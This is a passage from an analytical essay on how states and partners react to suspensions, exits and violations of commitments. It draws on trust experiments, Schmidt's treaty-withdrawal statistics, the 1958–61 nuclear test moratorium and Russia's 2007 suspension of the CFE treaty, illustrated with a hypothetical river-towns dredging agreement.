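Since children so young can tell the cases apart, partners probably don't need to know international law to distinguish a breach from a breakdown. But the children could see what had happened, whereas Overton can tell only that Netherton has stopped. Netherton's pause also falls between the experimental versions, because the town chose to stop, but partly because its dredger was leaking.

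Schweitzer, Hershey and Bradlow studied trust after a lapse in *Promises and Lies* (2006). Participants decided repeatedly how far to trust a partner who at first behaved badly and later behaved well. Trust recovered after a run of trustworthy behaviour, and it recovered faster when the partner promised to do better. When the partner had also deceived participants, trust never fully recovered, even with a promise, an apology and the same run of good behaviour.

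Together with the results from Nottingham, this suggests that a false excuse is a poor choice for anyone who expects to stay in the partnership. It makes the partner somewhat more patient in the next round, but if the partner finds out, later performance may not repair the damage. A liar in Nottingham ran little risk of this, because the partner could never find out for certain. The mayor of Netherton runs a larger risk, because Overton's engineer may visit, or the mechanic may reveal not having repaired the dredger.

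The result also affects how much Overton should worry when Netherton gives an honest but unflattering reason for a pause. If Netherton admits in April that it stopped because it mismanaged its budget, Overton may think it less competent but will have more reason to trust its later letters.

### Whether a gesture reassures

All these experiments begin with a failure to cooperate. Yoder and Haynes studied the opposite case, a cooperative move that might reassure a wary partner, so their results bear more directly on restraint pauses. They tested Kydd's two-round model on 321 people at Purdue University, almost all undergraduates.

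The experimenters made players trustworthy or untrustworthy by paying them differently. In the final round, a trustworthy player earned $1 if both players cooperated and 67 cents for exploiting a cooperative partner. These amounts were reversed for an untrustworthy player. Either type earned 33 cents if neither player cooperated and nothing if their partner exploited them. Players knew their own type and the chance that their partner was trustworthy, which was one third, one half or two thirds. The opening round had the same payoffs multiplied by a weight between 0.2 and 2. After that round, players guessed their partner's type, said how sure they were, and earned 50 cents for a correct guess.

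The stakes of the opening round affected play much as Kydd predicted. When the round's weight was 0.2, trustworthy players made fewer than 60% of the cooperative moves, so cooperating was only weak evidence that a player was trustworthy. When the weight was 2, they made nearly 85% of the cooperative moves, but few players risked cooperating. At weights in between, cooperative moves were both fairly common and fairly informative, and pairs of trustworthy players were most likely to cooperate in the final round.

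Trustworthy pairs still failed more often than not. Across all levels of trust, their cooperation in the final round peaked at just over 40%, at a weight of 0.6. With high initial trust, the peak was 54%. With low trust, they failed 60% to 80% of the time even at intermediate stakes. Kydd's model predicts that every trustworthy pair should have succeeded under 14 of the 18 combinations of trust and stakes.

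A pair fails if either member holds back, so these figures overstate how distrustful individual players were. If the two decided independently, a success rate of 54% means that about 73% of trustworthy players cooperated, and a rate of 20% means that about 45% did. Even 73% is well below the certainty in the model, but it means that most people in the better conditions were willing to take the risk. Larger groups are less likely to succeed. If five partners each have an independent 73% chance of carrying on, the chance that all five do is about 21%.

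Caution with money alone does not explain why some players held back. With high trust and a weight of 0.6, a trustworthy player could expect 91 cents from cooperating in the opening round and 65 cents from stopping, given how others actually behaved. Players did not improve with practice, although each session included at least 24 games.

Players' beliefs better explain why some of them did not cooperate. Yoder and Haynes studied trustworthy players in conditions where cooperating at the start was the sensible choice, and compared those who cooperated with those who did not. When the partner made a cooperative move, trust rose by an average of 0.25 among those who had cooperated and 0.19 among those who had not. The cooperators also guessed the partner's type correctly more often, 79% of the time compared with 65%.

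For Overton and Netherton, this supports part of the advice from Kydd's model. A halt to gravel digging should involve a real sacrifice, though a smaller one than the project it is meant to make possible. The experiment gives much less support to Kydd's claim that the right first step will work however little trust there is. Low initial trust persisted into the final round, even at stakes where the opening move should have overcome it. Two rounds are too few to show whether the harm would have worn off. Gorbachev's moratorium lasted 19 months, which gave him more chances than these players had.

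### What survey respondents make of foreign governments

The players at Purdue had no history with each other and no opinions about each other's religion or nationality. Survey experiments include some of this context. The researcher describes a situation to respondents, varies one detail at random, and compares the answers.

Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, in *The Price of Peace* (2020), asked members of the American public how they read Iran's concessions in the 2015 agreement, in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in return for relief from sanctions. Costly signals changed respondents' views, but mostly among those who were least suspicious to begin with, so opinion became more divided.

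Under Bayes' rule, a gesture can bring two people's levels of trust closer together if they agree about what it means. Suppose two members of Overton's council start with trust of 0.7 and 0.4, and both think a trustworthy town is five times as likely as an untrustworthy one to stop digging gravel. After the halt, their trust should rise to 0.92 and 0.77, half as far apart as before. If the second councillor thinks a trustworthy town is only 1.2 times as likely to stop, she ends at 0.44 and the gap grows. Her conclusion is also consistent with the rule, and she may have good reason to suspect a stunt, as many American officials did in 1985. But if suspicious people always find such a reason, one-sided gestures will mostly please the partner's doves, and a government that wants a response from the hawks will have to give them something they can check.

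Yoder and Haynes cite Kertzer and McGraw, who found that some people are disposed to assume the worst about other countries and others are not. This fits the Purdue experiment, in which pessimists and optimists played the same game for the same money. A partner's reaction may therefore depend on who is in office when the letter arrives.

Seok Joon Kim's survey experiments show a second asymmetry, in which American respondents gave more weight to hostile acts than to conciliatory ones. If partners generally do the same, a suspension loses more trust than a comparable restraint pause gains, and resuming performance will not fully restore the lost trust. Netherton could then stop dredging, stop digging gravel as a goodwill gesture, and end up less trusted than if it had done neither.

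That bias may be reasonable. In the earlier calculation of Overton's trust, a suspension lowered trust more than a year of ordinary dredging raised it, although both effects came from the same assumptions about how the two types behave. Researchers who use a survey to compare one hostile act with one friendly one can't easily tell an irrational bias from a belief that hostile acts are rarer and so more informative.

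*Crafting Commitment*, Leppo's 2025 dissertation, reports two survey experiments on formal alliances. In the first, students at the University of Georgia read about an alliance in versions that varied the level of threat and the precision of the agreement, meaning how far its wording limits the ways a state can interpret its obligations. When the agreement was precise, respondents expected a violation to do more damage to a state's reputation, and they also felt more committed to the alliance.

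A precise agreement therefore seems both to make partners more inclined to perform and to make a stop look worse. This may be one reason why states write vague promises when they think they might have to suspend them. Escape clauses are another option, since they can specify precisely when a party may stop. Leppo's students were judging violations, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have judged a permitted suspension as harshly.

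The same respondents felt less committed to the alliance when the weaker partner tried to renegotiate its terms. A bargaining move can therefore do harm even if everyone keeps doing their part. For the mayor of Netherton, asking openly for a larger share of the bridge money is probably safer than holding back the dredger until she gets it, but the request can still weaken her partner's commitment.

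Leppo also surveyed South Korean citizens about how they would respond to allies of varying reliability. An unreliable ally made them trust the agreement less and want less military integration with that ally. In effect, they wanted to stay in the alliance but depend on it less. Overton could do something similar by keeping the dredging agreement and buying a second dredger. An observer who checked only whether the agreement was still in force would miss this change.

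### Students, officials and the missing explanation

The money in these experiments was small. At Harvard, a partner's defection cost a player at most 8 points, or about 27 cents, and the average player went home with $22. Decisions took an average of 1.3 seconds at Harvard and 1.8 seconds in Nottingham. Such quick choices about cents may show people's first instincts about lapses, which are relevant because ministers have instincts too. But they leave out most of what a government does before answering a letter, such as consulting lawyers, asking the other side what it meant, and worrying about looking weak to voters.

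Higher stakes could make a government more or less likely to retaliate. A government with more to lose has more reason to investigate first, but also more reason to fear exploitation, and such fear kept trustworthy players from cooperating at Purdue.

Yoder and Haynes argue that their students are likely to be less practised at this kind of reasoning than policymakers, if the two groups differ. In that case officials would follow Kydd's model more closely, and the shortfall in cooperation would be smaller among them. That is plausible but untested, and there is some evidence that professionals behave differently. In a study by Mintz, Redd and Vedlitz, which Yoder and Haynes cite, military officers and students differed significantly in their choices and in how they gathered information. The officers collected less information and were less willing to do nothing. Such an officer might answer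 Netherton's letter sooner than an undergraduate would, and with less information.

The survey respondents are members of the public, who don't decide whether to suspend a treaty. Their views affect leaders through elections and the press, so the surveys may be better evidence of how far the public would let a leader forgive a partner than of whether the leader will want to.

The limits on what players could say are a more serious gap for anyone trying to understand pauses. Rand and colleagues showed players what a partner had intended, but not why. Arechar and colleagues let players make a claim about one move, at the same time as the move. Players at Purdue could not send messages. No player in these experiments could announce in advance that they would sit out the next two rounds, explain why, and name the round in which they would return.

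Such an experiment would not be hard to design. The computer could sometimes make cooperation very expensive for one player for a few rounds, as a broken dredger does, and any player could announce a pause and blame it on that expense. In some sessions the partner could pay a few points to check the story. Researchers could then measure how often people pause without cause, how many partners pay to check, and whether players who return on the promised date regain the trust they had before. The evidence from Harvard and Nottingham suggests that a checked explanation would protect cooperation far better than an unchecked one, and that a second unchecked explanation would hardly protect it at all. It is harder to guess whether naming a date would help, because it lets honest players prove themselves but also lets dishonest ones stop cooperating for two rounds before anybody can call the pause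 a lie.

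## Statistical studies of cooperation after exits and violations

Political scientists have compiled large records of states that left treaties or broke alliances, and have compared how other states treated them afterwards. They have much less data on suspensions, so most of this evidence concerns acts more drastic than a pause.

### Counting the treaties that partners stop joining

*Damaged Relations*, by the political scientist Averell Schmidt, tests whether leaving one treaty makes it harder to attract partners to others. Schmidt used the United Nations' public register of treaties to collect 74,255 ratifications of 2,579 multilateral treaties between 1945 and 2010, along with 1,430 withdrawals. Many withdrawals were uncontroversial because the members ended a treaty together or replaced it with a new one. That left 572 unilateral exits, in which one state left and the others remained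 bound. Schmidt concentrated on 222 initial exits, in which a state was the first to leave a treaty, because members might already have expected later ones.

He measured cooperation by counting how many of the exiting state's existing treaties another state ratified each year. In 1975, for example, Canada ratified four treaties to which the United States already belonged. Because the exiting state had already joined these treaties, a fall in the count reflects other states' choices.

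Schmidt then matched each remaining member with up to five non-members that had resembled it over the previous four years in trade, military capabilities, level of democracy and how often they had joined treaties with the exiting state. His method, difference-in-differences, compares the changes in the two groups. If members go from 2.1 treaties a year to 1.8 while similar non-members go from 2.1 to 2.0, the estimated effect of the exit is a fall of 0.2, because the other 0.1 would probably have happened anyway.

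After an exit, members ratified 7.9% fewer treaties with the exiting state over seven years than they otherwise would have. The shortfall was 5.3% one year after the exit and peaked at 9.8% three years later. The 7.9% estimate appears in both Schmidt's working paper and the published article.

The average treaty had about 25 members. Together they would have made 368 such ratifications over the seven years, but they made 29 fewer, or little more than one fewer per member. That is a noticeable loss but hardly a breakdown in cooperation. The size of the effect is also less certain than its direction. In simpler regressions without the matching, Schmidt found a fall of only 2.0% to 3.4%, and for exits before about 1980 he could not distinguish the effect from zero.

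### What the bystanders did

Suppose a third town, Weirham, has no part in the dredging agreement but reads about Netherton's letter in the newspaper. If Weirham started with the same beliefs about Netherton as Overton did, its trust should fall just as far. In the simplest accounts of reputation, treaty withdrawal works the same way. It is public, so every state should draw the same conclusion about the exiting state's reliability and become warier of it.

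Non-members in Schmidt's data did not become warier. Their ratifications with the exiting state rose by about 1%, but this could easily be chance, since his standard errors imply a true change over six years of anywhere from a fall of about 1% to a rise of about 2%. Schmidt cautions that this is a before-and-after comparison, with no other group to show what would have happened without the exit.

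He also considered whether non-members were unaware of the exits. If so, members and non-members should have differed most after exits from small, obscure treaties, but they differed most after exits from large ones.

Schmidt concludes that states learn mainly from their own experience. Treaty members have seen a commitment to them broken, often have to defend the treaty in public, and bear the consequences. His result fits Gilbert's example of the walk to the bank, in which Marta is entitled to rebuke José for stopping but a bystander is not.

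The result counts against a simple reputation account, but it doesn't show that outsiders learn nothing. A state that joins a copyright convention with dozens of members risks little on any one of them, so it may trust the exiting state less and still ratify. Weirham might similarly join a river-wide flood warning scheme that includes Netherton, yet refuse to build a bridge with Netherton. Members may also ratify less because they are angry or want to punish the exiting state, even if they trust it as much as before. Schmidt's count can't distinguish these motives from a fall in trust.

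### How salience and cost change the reaction

The fall was larger after exits that were likely to attract attention. Schmidt had no direct measure of attention, so he used four substitutes: whether the exiting state was a major power, whether the treaty had at least 20 members, whether it was the founding charter of an international organisation, and whether states had deposited it with the UN Secretary-General, who handles the most prominent treaties. All four gave the same result. In treaties with fewer than 19 members, he found no statistically significant effect, so the 7.9% may not apply to two towns, or to any commitment among a handful of parties.

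To test whether the harm caused by an exit matters, Schmidt separated economic and security treaties, where an exit directly harms the remaining members, from human rights and environmental treaties, where the harm is more diffuse. Exits from either group reduced later cooperation within that group, but only exits from economic and security treaties clearly reduced cooperation in the other. A state that leaves a trade agreement may therefore find it harder to attract partners to an environmental one, while the reverse effect is weaker and may not exist. Only nine of the 222 exits were from security treaties, so the results for economic and security treaties mostly reflect economic ones.

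### France and NATO's status of forces agreement, 1966

Because there were so few security exits to count, Schmidt examined one closely. In March 1966 President Charles de Gaulle announced that France would withdraw from the agreement that gave allied forces their legal status in France. France stayed in the alliance, but NATO had to move its headquarters from Paris to Brussels. Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary, estimated that leaving France would cost the United States between $175 million and $275 million.

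De Gaulle had said in 1958 that he would quit NATO if he governed France, and NATO members had been preparing for this since the summer of 1965. The allies were still furious, although an act that everyone expects should hardly change anyone's beliefs. President Lyndon Johnson had ordered American officials to avoid recriminations and reprisals "no matter what the temptation". When de Gaulle told Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, that American troops must leave, Rusk asked whether that included the dead ones in military cemeteries. Charles Bohlen, the American ambassador in Paris, had urged civility before the announcement but called for retribution afterward. American and West German officials then pressed France for larger concessions over its troops in Germany.

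Relative to other states, NATO members began ratifying fewer treaties with France in 1966. States outside the alliance showed little sign of doubting France. Schmidt found 46 articles about France and NATO in the Japan Times that March and April, and none reported a comment from a Japanese official. The Soviet ambassador said his country would gladly sign an alliance with France. Neither reaction is strong evidence about reputation, because Japan had lost nothing and Moscow stood to gain from a split in NATO whether or not it thought France reliable.

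By 1972 NATO members were again ratifying treaties with France at the old rate, whereas in the full sample the rate was still depressed ten years after an exit. Many officials had blamed de Gaulle personally and expected to wait him out, and the recovery began around the time of his death in 1970. But across all the exits Schmidt studied, a change of leader made no real difference to the fall in ratifications, so France may be an exception. The case is also confounded, because France had boycotted European Community meetings from mid-1965 and had already strained relations with five of these allies.

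### Violations in hard times and easy times

Overton's council would lose less trust after the letter if half the towns on the river had stopped dredging that year. Suppose that in a severe drought a trustworthy town suspends dredging with probability 0.4 and an untrustworthy one with probability 0.6. Overton's trust would then fall from 0.8 to 0.73, compared with 0.44 in an ordinary year.

Governments seem to consider the circumstances when they judge a state that broke an alliance. *How International Reputation Matters* (LeVeck and Narang, 2017) found that states that broke alliances in "harder times", when many others were doing the same, were more likely to gain new alliances later than states that broke them in "easier times".

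The online appendix to *How International Reputation Matters* lists unreliability scores that give a violation more weight when fewer other states were defaulting. Mali and Malta each have one recorded violation, but Mali received a score of 6 for its violation in 1960, while Malta received 81 for its violation in 1987. France had reached 56 after three violations between 1935 and 1939, when European alliances were collapsing. Its fourth, under de Gaulle in 1966, came in a quiet period and added about as much as the first three combined, raising its score to 113, the highest listed.

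These scores predicted new alliances fairly consistently, while a simple count of past violations predicted them only weakly. After a single violation, a state's chance of gaining an alliance dropped immediately, then rose for about 15 years. LeVeck and Narang measured whether a state gained any new alliance, so their result can't show whether former partners or strangers held back. Still, the result gives a party that wants to pause a reason to do so when others are visibly struggling too, and it gives a partner deciding how to respond a reason to check how many others in the same position have kept going.

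### Whether others follow

When one member leaves a treaty, others may follow, which is the closest thing in these records to a reciprocal suspension. Of the 572 unilateral exits in Schmidt's data, 350 came after another state had already left the same treaty. He calls exits contagious, citing a 2019 article by Inken von Borzyskowski and Felicity Vabulas. But the count alone can't establish contagion, because an outdated treaty can lose several members even if each decides independently.

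Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, concluded that contagion is not the norm. They found 387 withdrawals from international organisations between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year. They attribute clusters of withdrawals to geopolitical turmoil, or to political change that leads one country to leave several organisations at once.

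Public opinion seems to follow a similar pattern. *Brexit Domino?* reports that the American withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement did not create strong popular pressure to leave in other countries, and that voters sometimes rally behind an institution under threat. Arias, in *When Trump withdraws from global agreements will the public follow*, also considers cascades of withdrawals unlikely.

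Withdrawals in general also do not lead to an organisation's death, according to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), although losing a founding member can hasten it. Departures by economically powerful states even seem to help organisations survive, often because the remaining members make reforms or the state comes back. In a later paper, Schmidt found that after a state leaves a treaty, members reform that treaty more but reform similar treaties with comparable memberships less. The second effect was larger, so observers who look only at the treaty the state left may miss the damage.

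### What a reputation attaches to

Scholars have long disagreed about whether a broken commitment harms a state's reputation with everyone, only with certain partners or on certain subjects, or hardly at all. *Reputational Costs Beyond Treaty Exclusion* (Blandford 2011) sets out several of these positions. The legal scholar Andrew Guzman treats reputation as collateral, so a state that breaks its word will find others less willing to make concessions in exchange for its promises. Guzman doubts that this is enough to restrain states when their security is at stake. Blandford argues that the penalty is heavier for security commitments, because a state that breaks one looks dangerous as well as unreliable, and its rivals respond by arming and forming alliances against it.

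Others think the damage is more limited. George Downs and Michael Jones argue that a state has several reputations, so it may be unreliable on trade and dependable on arms control. Rachel Brewster adds that a new government can often repair the harm its predecessor did. Schmidt instead ties the damage to the state's relationship with the partners it left.

The most sceptical position is that past conduct matters little once power and interests are taken into account. Daryl Press argues this about military threats, but whether a state will fight is a different trait from whether it keeps agreements. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* replies that sceptics who look only at coercive threats miss other settings in which reputation matters, and that states seek partners who have upheld their alliances.

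| Where the damage falls | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| On the state's dealings with everyone | Withdrawing states look riskier to investors and are less likely to win a seat on the UN Security Council | Non-members ratify treaties with them as before |
| On its relationship with the partners it left | Only members cut back their ratifications | Investors and UN voters include many outsiders |
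| On the subject of the broken agreement | Exits from human rights and environmental treaties do little clear harm elsewhere | Exits from economic and security treaties do |
| Almost nowhere | The fall in ratifications is modest | It mostly begins after the exit, not before |

The findings about investors and the Security Council come from *The Consequences of IO Withdrawal for Exiting States* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2025). They are the best statistical evidence here for a general reputation, because investors have usually lost nothing themselves when a state leaves an organisation. However, investors may partly be reacting to the political upheaval that led to the withdrawal. The paper also finds that withdrawing from economic organisations had limited material consequences on average.

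These findings are easier to reconcile if different audiences have different decisions to make. An investor has to judge one state's future conduct and will use whatever evidence exists. A government considering a large treaty can mostly ignore any single member's record unless that member has let it down before. Netherton will probably get the coolest response from Overton, and some caution from potential lenders.

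A state that has left many treaties isn't necessarily untrustworthy. In *Principled and Pragmatic Exit*, Bang-Jensen identified more than 4,800 treaty withdrawals between 1919 and 2019. The states most prone to leaving included Canada, Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan, which are among those most invested in international cooperation. Some exits were principled. For example, states with strong rights for women and workers were more likely to leave old labour conventions that restricted women's work in the name of protecting them.

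### The little data on suspensions

None of these studies measures how partners treat a state after it declares a suspension. Schmidt's raw category of withdrawals includes notices of suspension, but he doesn't analyse them separately. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas also recorded suspensions, but in their cases an organisation suspended a member, often as a punishment.

The best-known data on states suspending their own obligations concern derogations, the notices governments give when they suspend certain human rights during an emergency. Hafner-Burton, Helfer and Fariss (2011), in *Emergency and Escape*, studied derogations from 1976 to 2007. They argue that governments use these notices to gain time from voters, courts and interest groups at home, and to assure them that the restrictions are lawful and temporary. Stable democracies and states with strong courts were the most likely to give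 notice. The study doesn't measure whether treaty partners trusted those states less afterwards. Its findings also suggest that comparing announced suspensions with silent violations would overstate how well notice preserves trust, because governments that answer to courts and voters may be more trustworthy to begin with.

About half of the withdrawals from international organisations were temporary. The United States has left UNESCO and returned twice, and in 2025 it announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026. Members therefore have some reason to treat even a formal exit as a possible pause, and von Borzyskowski and Vabulas advise them not to treat an announced withdrawal as final. But the United States had been out of UNESCO for nearly 20 years when it returned in 2003, which is very different from missing one spring's dredging.

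### What it takes to reason from exits to pauses

Using Schmidt's estimate to predict the effect of a suspension requires assuming that partners see a suspension as a milder form of exit. This is plausible if the suspending party is likely to return. It is less plausible if the party still benefits from its partners' compliance, as a party that has left does not. Legality also matters, because all but two of Schmidt's 222 exits complied with the treaty's notice rules, whereas the legal basis for a suspension is often disputed, as Ukraine's was.

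He counted the new treaties that members joined, but Overton also cares more about whether they kept performing the old one. The estimate doesn't apply to a restraint pause, because such a pause lets nobody down.

Selection is a harder problem, because states may suspend when relations are already failing. In a hypothetical set of 100 pairs of states, 20 are on bad terms. Each of these 20 signs one treaty a year and has a 50% chance of a suspension, while each of the other 80 signs two treaties a year and has a 5% chance. Even if suspensions had no effect, the 14 pairs expected to have one would average 1.3 treaties a year, against 1.9 for the rest. A researcher who ignored the earlier state of relations would wrongly conclude that suspending reduces cooperation by nearly a third.

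Schmidt avoids the simplest version of this mistake, because he compared each state with its own past and found no consistent fall in members' ratifications before an exit. But his method can't rule out that members were reacting to a quarrel that began at about the same time as the exit. For example, a new government might insult its neighbours and leave a treaty in the same month, and the neighbours might be reacting to the insults.

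The states that leave are not a random sample. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas found that these states tend to be losing power and to want different policies than the other members do, and that states carry out only about one in ten of their threats to withdraw. If partners give way when a relationship is worth saving, the observed exits will come disproportionately from relationships already in trouble.

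Selection can also hide damage, because a government that expects a furious reaction may decide not to suspend, and the recorded cases would then be mostly those where partners were likely to be forgiving. Schmidt's data also omit states that stopped complying without giving notice and include exits from treaties that hardly anyone cared about, and he thinks both make his estimate too low. The loss of cooperation could be well above 7.9% for a prominent suspension that breaks the rules, but might be close to zero for a brief, well-explained one.

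## Three suspensions in arms control

Data on suspensions are scarce, so the better evidence on how partners read them comes from individual cases. In three of these, the Soviet Union or Russia stopped meeting an arms control commitment, and Western governments recorded what they thought it meant. The cases are not a fair sample, since all three involve the same country and most of the documents are Western. In 1961 the Soviet Union ended its restraint by resuming nuclear tests, while in 2007 and 2023 Russia mainly stopped inspections and the exchange of data.

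### The nuclear test moratorium, 1958–61

In August 1958, Eisenhower's *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts* proposed that the nuclear powers negotiate a permanent end to testing. He offered to stop American tests for a year once the talks began, unless the Soviet Union resumed its own. The talks opened in Geneva on 31 October, and the United States and Britain stopped testing. The Soviet Union kept testing for a few days before it stopped too. Eisenhower (1958) complained about these tests on 7 November in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, but the United States let this first lapse pass.

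The governments had signed no agreement, so the commitment consisted of their separate announcements, which did not match. In August 1959 the United States and Britain extended their halt in testing to the end of the year. The Soviet government replied that it would not test unless "the Western Powers" did (The Press, *Atom Tests*, 1959). *Time* pointed out that the United States had to choose between letting the halt continue and taking the blame for ending it.

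Eisenhower (1959), in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, announced on 29 December that the American moratorium would expire in two days. He said that the United States would then be free to test but would not do so without announcing it first, and that its laboratories would continue weapons research in the meantime. He blamed the lack of a treaty partly on Soviet experts who would not seriously discuss how well seismographs could detect underground explosions.

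From then on, the United States had promised only to warn the Soviet Union before resuming tests, while the Soviet Union had promised not to be the first to resume. Each still relied on the other's restraint, so the moratorium remained a shared commitment, but its terms were loose enough for either side to describe them in its own favour.

French tests weakened the Soviet pledge not to resume testing unless the Western powers did. France had not joined the moratorium, and it exploded its first bomb in February 1960. In a statement held by the United Nations, Czechoslovakia complained that the United States and Britain had done nothing to stop their ally's tests and had in fact supported them. If France counted as one of the Western powers, its tests released the Soviet Union from the pledge, although France was starting tests, not resuming them. The argument had some basis, since one member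 of an alliance can test on behalf of the rest. But the Soviet Union waited a year and a half after the first French explosion to resume testing, so the French tests look more like a justification than a cause.

#### What Washington suspected beforehand

By the summer of 1961 American officials were already worried that the Soviet Union was testing nuclear weapons in secret, although they had no evidence that it had. A panel of scientists under Wolfgang Panofsky reviewed the question for President John F. Kennedy that July. The summary in the U.S. State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* states that the panel did not know whether the Soviet Union had tested secretly. The panel had seen some suspicious activity, but it was equally consistent with other work, and underground tests might have left no trace. The panel thought the Soviet Union could take the technical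 lead after three or four years of extensive secret testing if the United States held back, but it considered no American test urgent enough to rule out a reasonable delay.

The Pentagon responded differently to the same uncertainty. In *Letter From the Director of Defense Research and Engineering*, Brown agreed that the evidence was inconclusive but thought it "prudent to assume" that secret testing might have gone on since November 1958. On that assumption, nearly three of the panel's three or four years had already passed. His department wanted to resume underground tests as soon as it was politically expedient.

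Brown's position was defensible, because three years without a discovery are reassuring only if secret testing would probably have been discovered. Suppose an official began with a 30% suspicion of secret testing. If inspectors had a 0.8 probability of catching it each year, three years without a discovery would reduce the suspicion to below 1%. If American intelligence working alone had only a 0.1 probability each year, the suspicion would still be 24%, so the Soviet Union may have kept its word for all three years and earned almost no trust for it.

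The White House was also preparing for the moratorium to end. In *Memorandum by the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs*, Bundy (1961) recorded a plan to send the American negotiator, Arthur Dean, back to Geneva in late August for "one last try" at a treaty. In August, Bundy suggested in *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy* how the National Security Council might weigh whether to resume testing.

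#### The resumption and its readers

On the evening of 30 August, Washington time, TASS broadcast that the Soviet Union would test again. The first explosion came on 1 September, and more than 40 followed within about two months, most of them in the atmosphere. The Soviet government set no end date for the tests, so this was closer to a withdrawal from the moratorium than to a suspension. Soviet diplomats still worked with the Americans on drafting general principles of disarmament while the tests continued.

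The Soviet announcement cited the crisis over Soviet efforts to change the status of West Berlin. According to the U.S. State Department's *Editorial Note*, American officials had learned of the announcement through intelligence. Their response was ready about two hours after the broadcast. In it, the White House (1961) dismissed Berlin as a pretext and inferred that the Soviet government had given up serious negotiation so that it would be free to test. The next day, the White House called the announcement "atomic blackmail".

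A week later the intelligence agencies gave the president a more careful reading in *Implications of the Soviet Resumption of Nuclear Testing* (U.S. State Department, 1961). They thought the Soviet military had growing technical reasons to test, above all to develop defences against missiles. They also thought the Soviet leaders had expected the United States to resume first and take the blame. When it did not, and the West stood firm on Berlin, the leaders probably decided in late July to go ahead. The agencies did not mention the French tests among the motives. They expected harsher Soviet tactics to follow.

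They also wrote that "contingent" preparations at the test site had been under way for many months. The British Foreign Office said more bluntly, in a statement reprinted in Papers Past, a New Zealand newspaper archive, that tests take a long time to arrange, so the Russians must have been preparing them while they were still talking in Geneva. The following March, in the address published as the White House's *Nuclear Testing and Disarmament* (1962), Kennedy called the episode a deception and the preparations secret.

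The word "contingent" dropped out between September and March. It had mattered because a government prepares its test site both when it means to break a moratorium and when it expects its partner to. On 15 September, ten days after Kennedy ordered it, the United States carried out its own first underground test since the moratorium began, which suggests that it too had kept up some preparations. The Soviet preparations were therefore weaker evidence of bad faith than Kennedy suggested. The scale of the Soviet series was better evidence, because a country that only wanted to be ready in case the United States tested could have waited for it to test first, as the Soviet pledge required.

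Kennedy responded in stages. He and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, offered a ban on tests that produce fallout, without international inspection. Kennedy (1961), in *Statement by the President on Ordering Resumption of Underground Nuclear Tests*, kept that offer open until 9 September but ordered tests that would produce no fallout. In November he ordered preparations for tests in the atmosphere, and in March he announced that these would start in late April unless the Soviet Union first signed a treaty with proper controls. He vowed never again to offer "an uninspected moratorium", partly because, he argued, the United States could not keep good scientists waiting for years to run an experiment that might never happen. If he was right, an uninspected halt weakens a party that keeps it honestly more than one that quietly prepares for it to end.

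For a time American officials held this position even in private. The U.S. State Department's *Foreign Relations, 1961-1963, Arms Control and Disarmament* records a meeting after the Soviet series at which nobody objected to dropping the offer made with Macmillan, or to refusing it if the Soviet Union proposed it. Yet the treaty the three governments signed on 5 August 1963 was close to that offer. It bans tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, where other countries can detect them from a distance, but not underground. The National Security Archive (2003) describes how pressure on both sides to test ended the moratorium and shaped this treaty.

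The commitment came back in under two years, now legally binding and without the part that nobody could check. The breach of 1961 does not fully explain this outcome, since the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 had frightened both governments in the meantime.

### The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, 2007–23

The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe (CFE), signed in 1990, limited tanks, artillery, combat aircraft and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Urals. It also required the parties to exchange data on their forces every year and admit inspectors. By 2007 it had 30 parties and had led to the destruction of thousands of Soviet-era weapons. A version adapted in 1999 for a Europe no longer divided into two blocs had not come into force, because NATO members would not ratify it until Russia settled a dispute over its troops in Moldova and Georgia.

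Russia gave notice in July 2007 and stopped implementing the treaty on 12 December. A few days later it did not take part in the annual data exchange. According to The Moscow Times, a senior Russian officer said that two mountain brigades had gone to the North Caucasus, outside the treaty's limits on flank forces. Russia had therefore given up some military restraint as well as the sharing of information. But it kept its seat in the Joint Consultative Group, where the parties discussed how the treaty was working, and said it hoped for a new agreement.

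Russia has given two different reasons for the suspension. At the time, it complained that NATO members had tied ratification to the dispute over Moldova and Georgia. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *Russian MFA Press and Information Department Comment* (2011) instead traces the suspension to NATO's enlargement and the military superiority it produced. NATO could have resolved the first complaint by ratifying the adapted treaty, but resolving the second would have meant undoing its enlargement. A partner trying to judge whether the suspension was a bargaining move or a first step towards exit would have wanted to know which complaint mattered more to Russia, though Russia may not have decided.

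The NATO allies took the suspension as a serious mistake that Russia might still correct. The *Alliance's statement on the Russian Federation's "suspension" of its CFE obligations* (2007) puts the word "suspend" in quotation marks, and the Arms Control Association, an American research group, noted that the treaty allowed withdrawal but not suspension. But the 22 allies that belonged to the treaty decided not to respond in kind "at this stage". They took part in that week's data exchange without Russia and kept meeting their treaty obligations for almost four years.

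The allies had several reasons for this patience. They said they wanted to resolve the impasse and keep the treaty's benefits. They also had obligations to the other parties, and stopping completely would have deprived countries that had done nothing wrong of those benefits. In July, NATO (2007) had called data and inspections the core of the treaty, and by continuing, the allies preserved both for everyone but Russia. If NATO was as superior in conventional arms as Russia complained, it also risked little by letting Russia see its forces for a few more years. The allies did not stop even after Russia fought a war in August 2008 with Georgia, another party to the treaty.

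Russia did not end its suspension while its partners waited. In 2010 the Obama administration began work on a framework for new talks. The Kyiv Post reports that it gave up in mid-2011 because Russia would neither accept the principle that a host country must consent to foreign troops nor return to compliance with the original treaty. Meanwhile, Russia was entitled to NATO's data but supplied none of its own.

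On 22 November 2011 the United States stopped accepting Russian inspections under the treaty and sending Russia its annual notifications and data. Other allies made similar announcements that month. The Jamestown Foundation's *US, NATO Acknowledge Russian Kill of CFE Treaty* reports that they all gave the same explanation, that they could not let Russia's lack of transparency and reciprocity continue indefinitely without countermeasures. According to the Arms Control Association, the United States kept meeting its obligations to every other party, promised to stay within the treaty's weapons limits, and offered to resume if Russia did. The Atlantic Council noted that State Department spokeswoman Victoria Nuland told reporters Washington was not giving up on conventional arms control.

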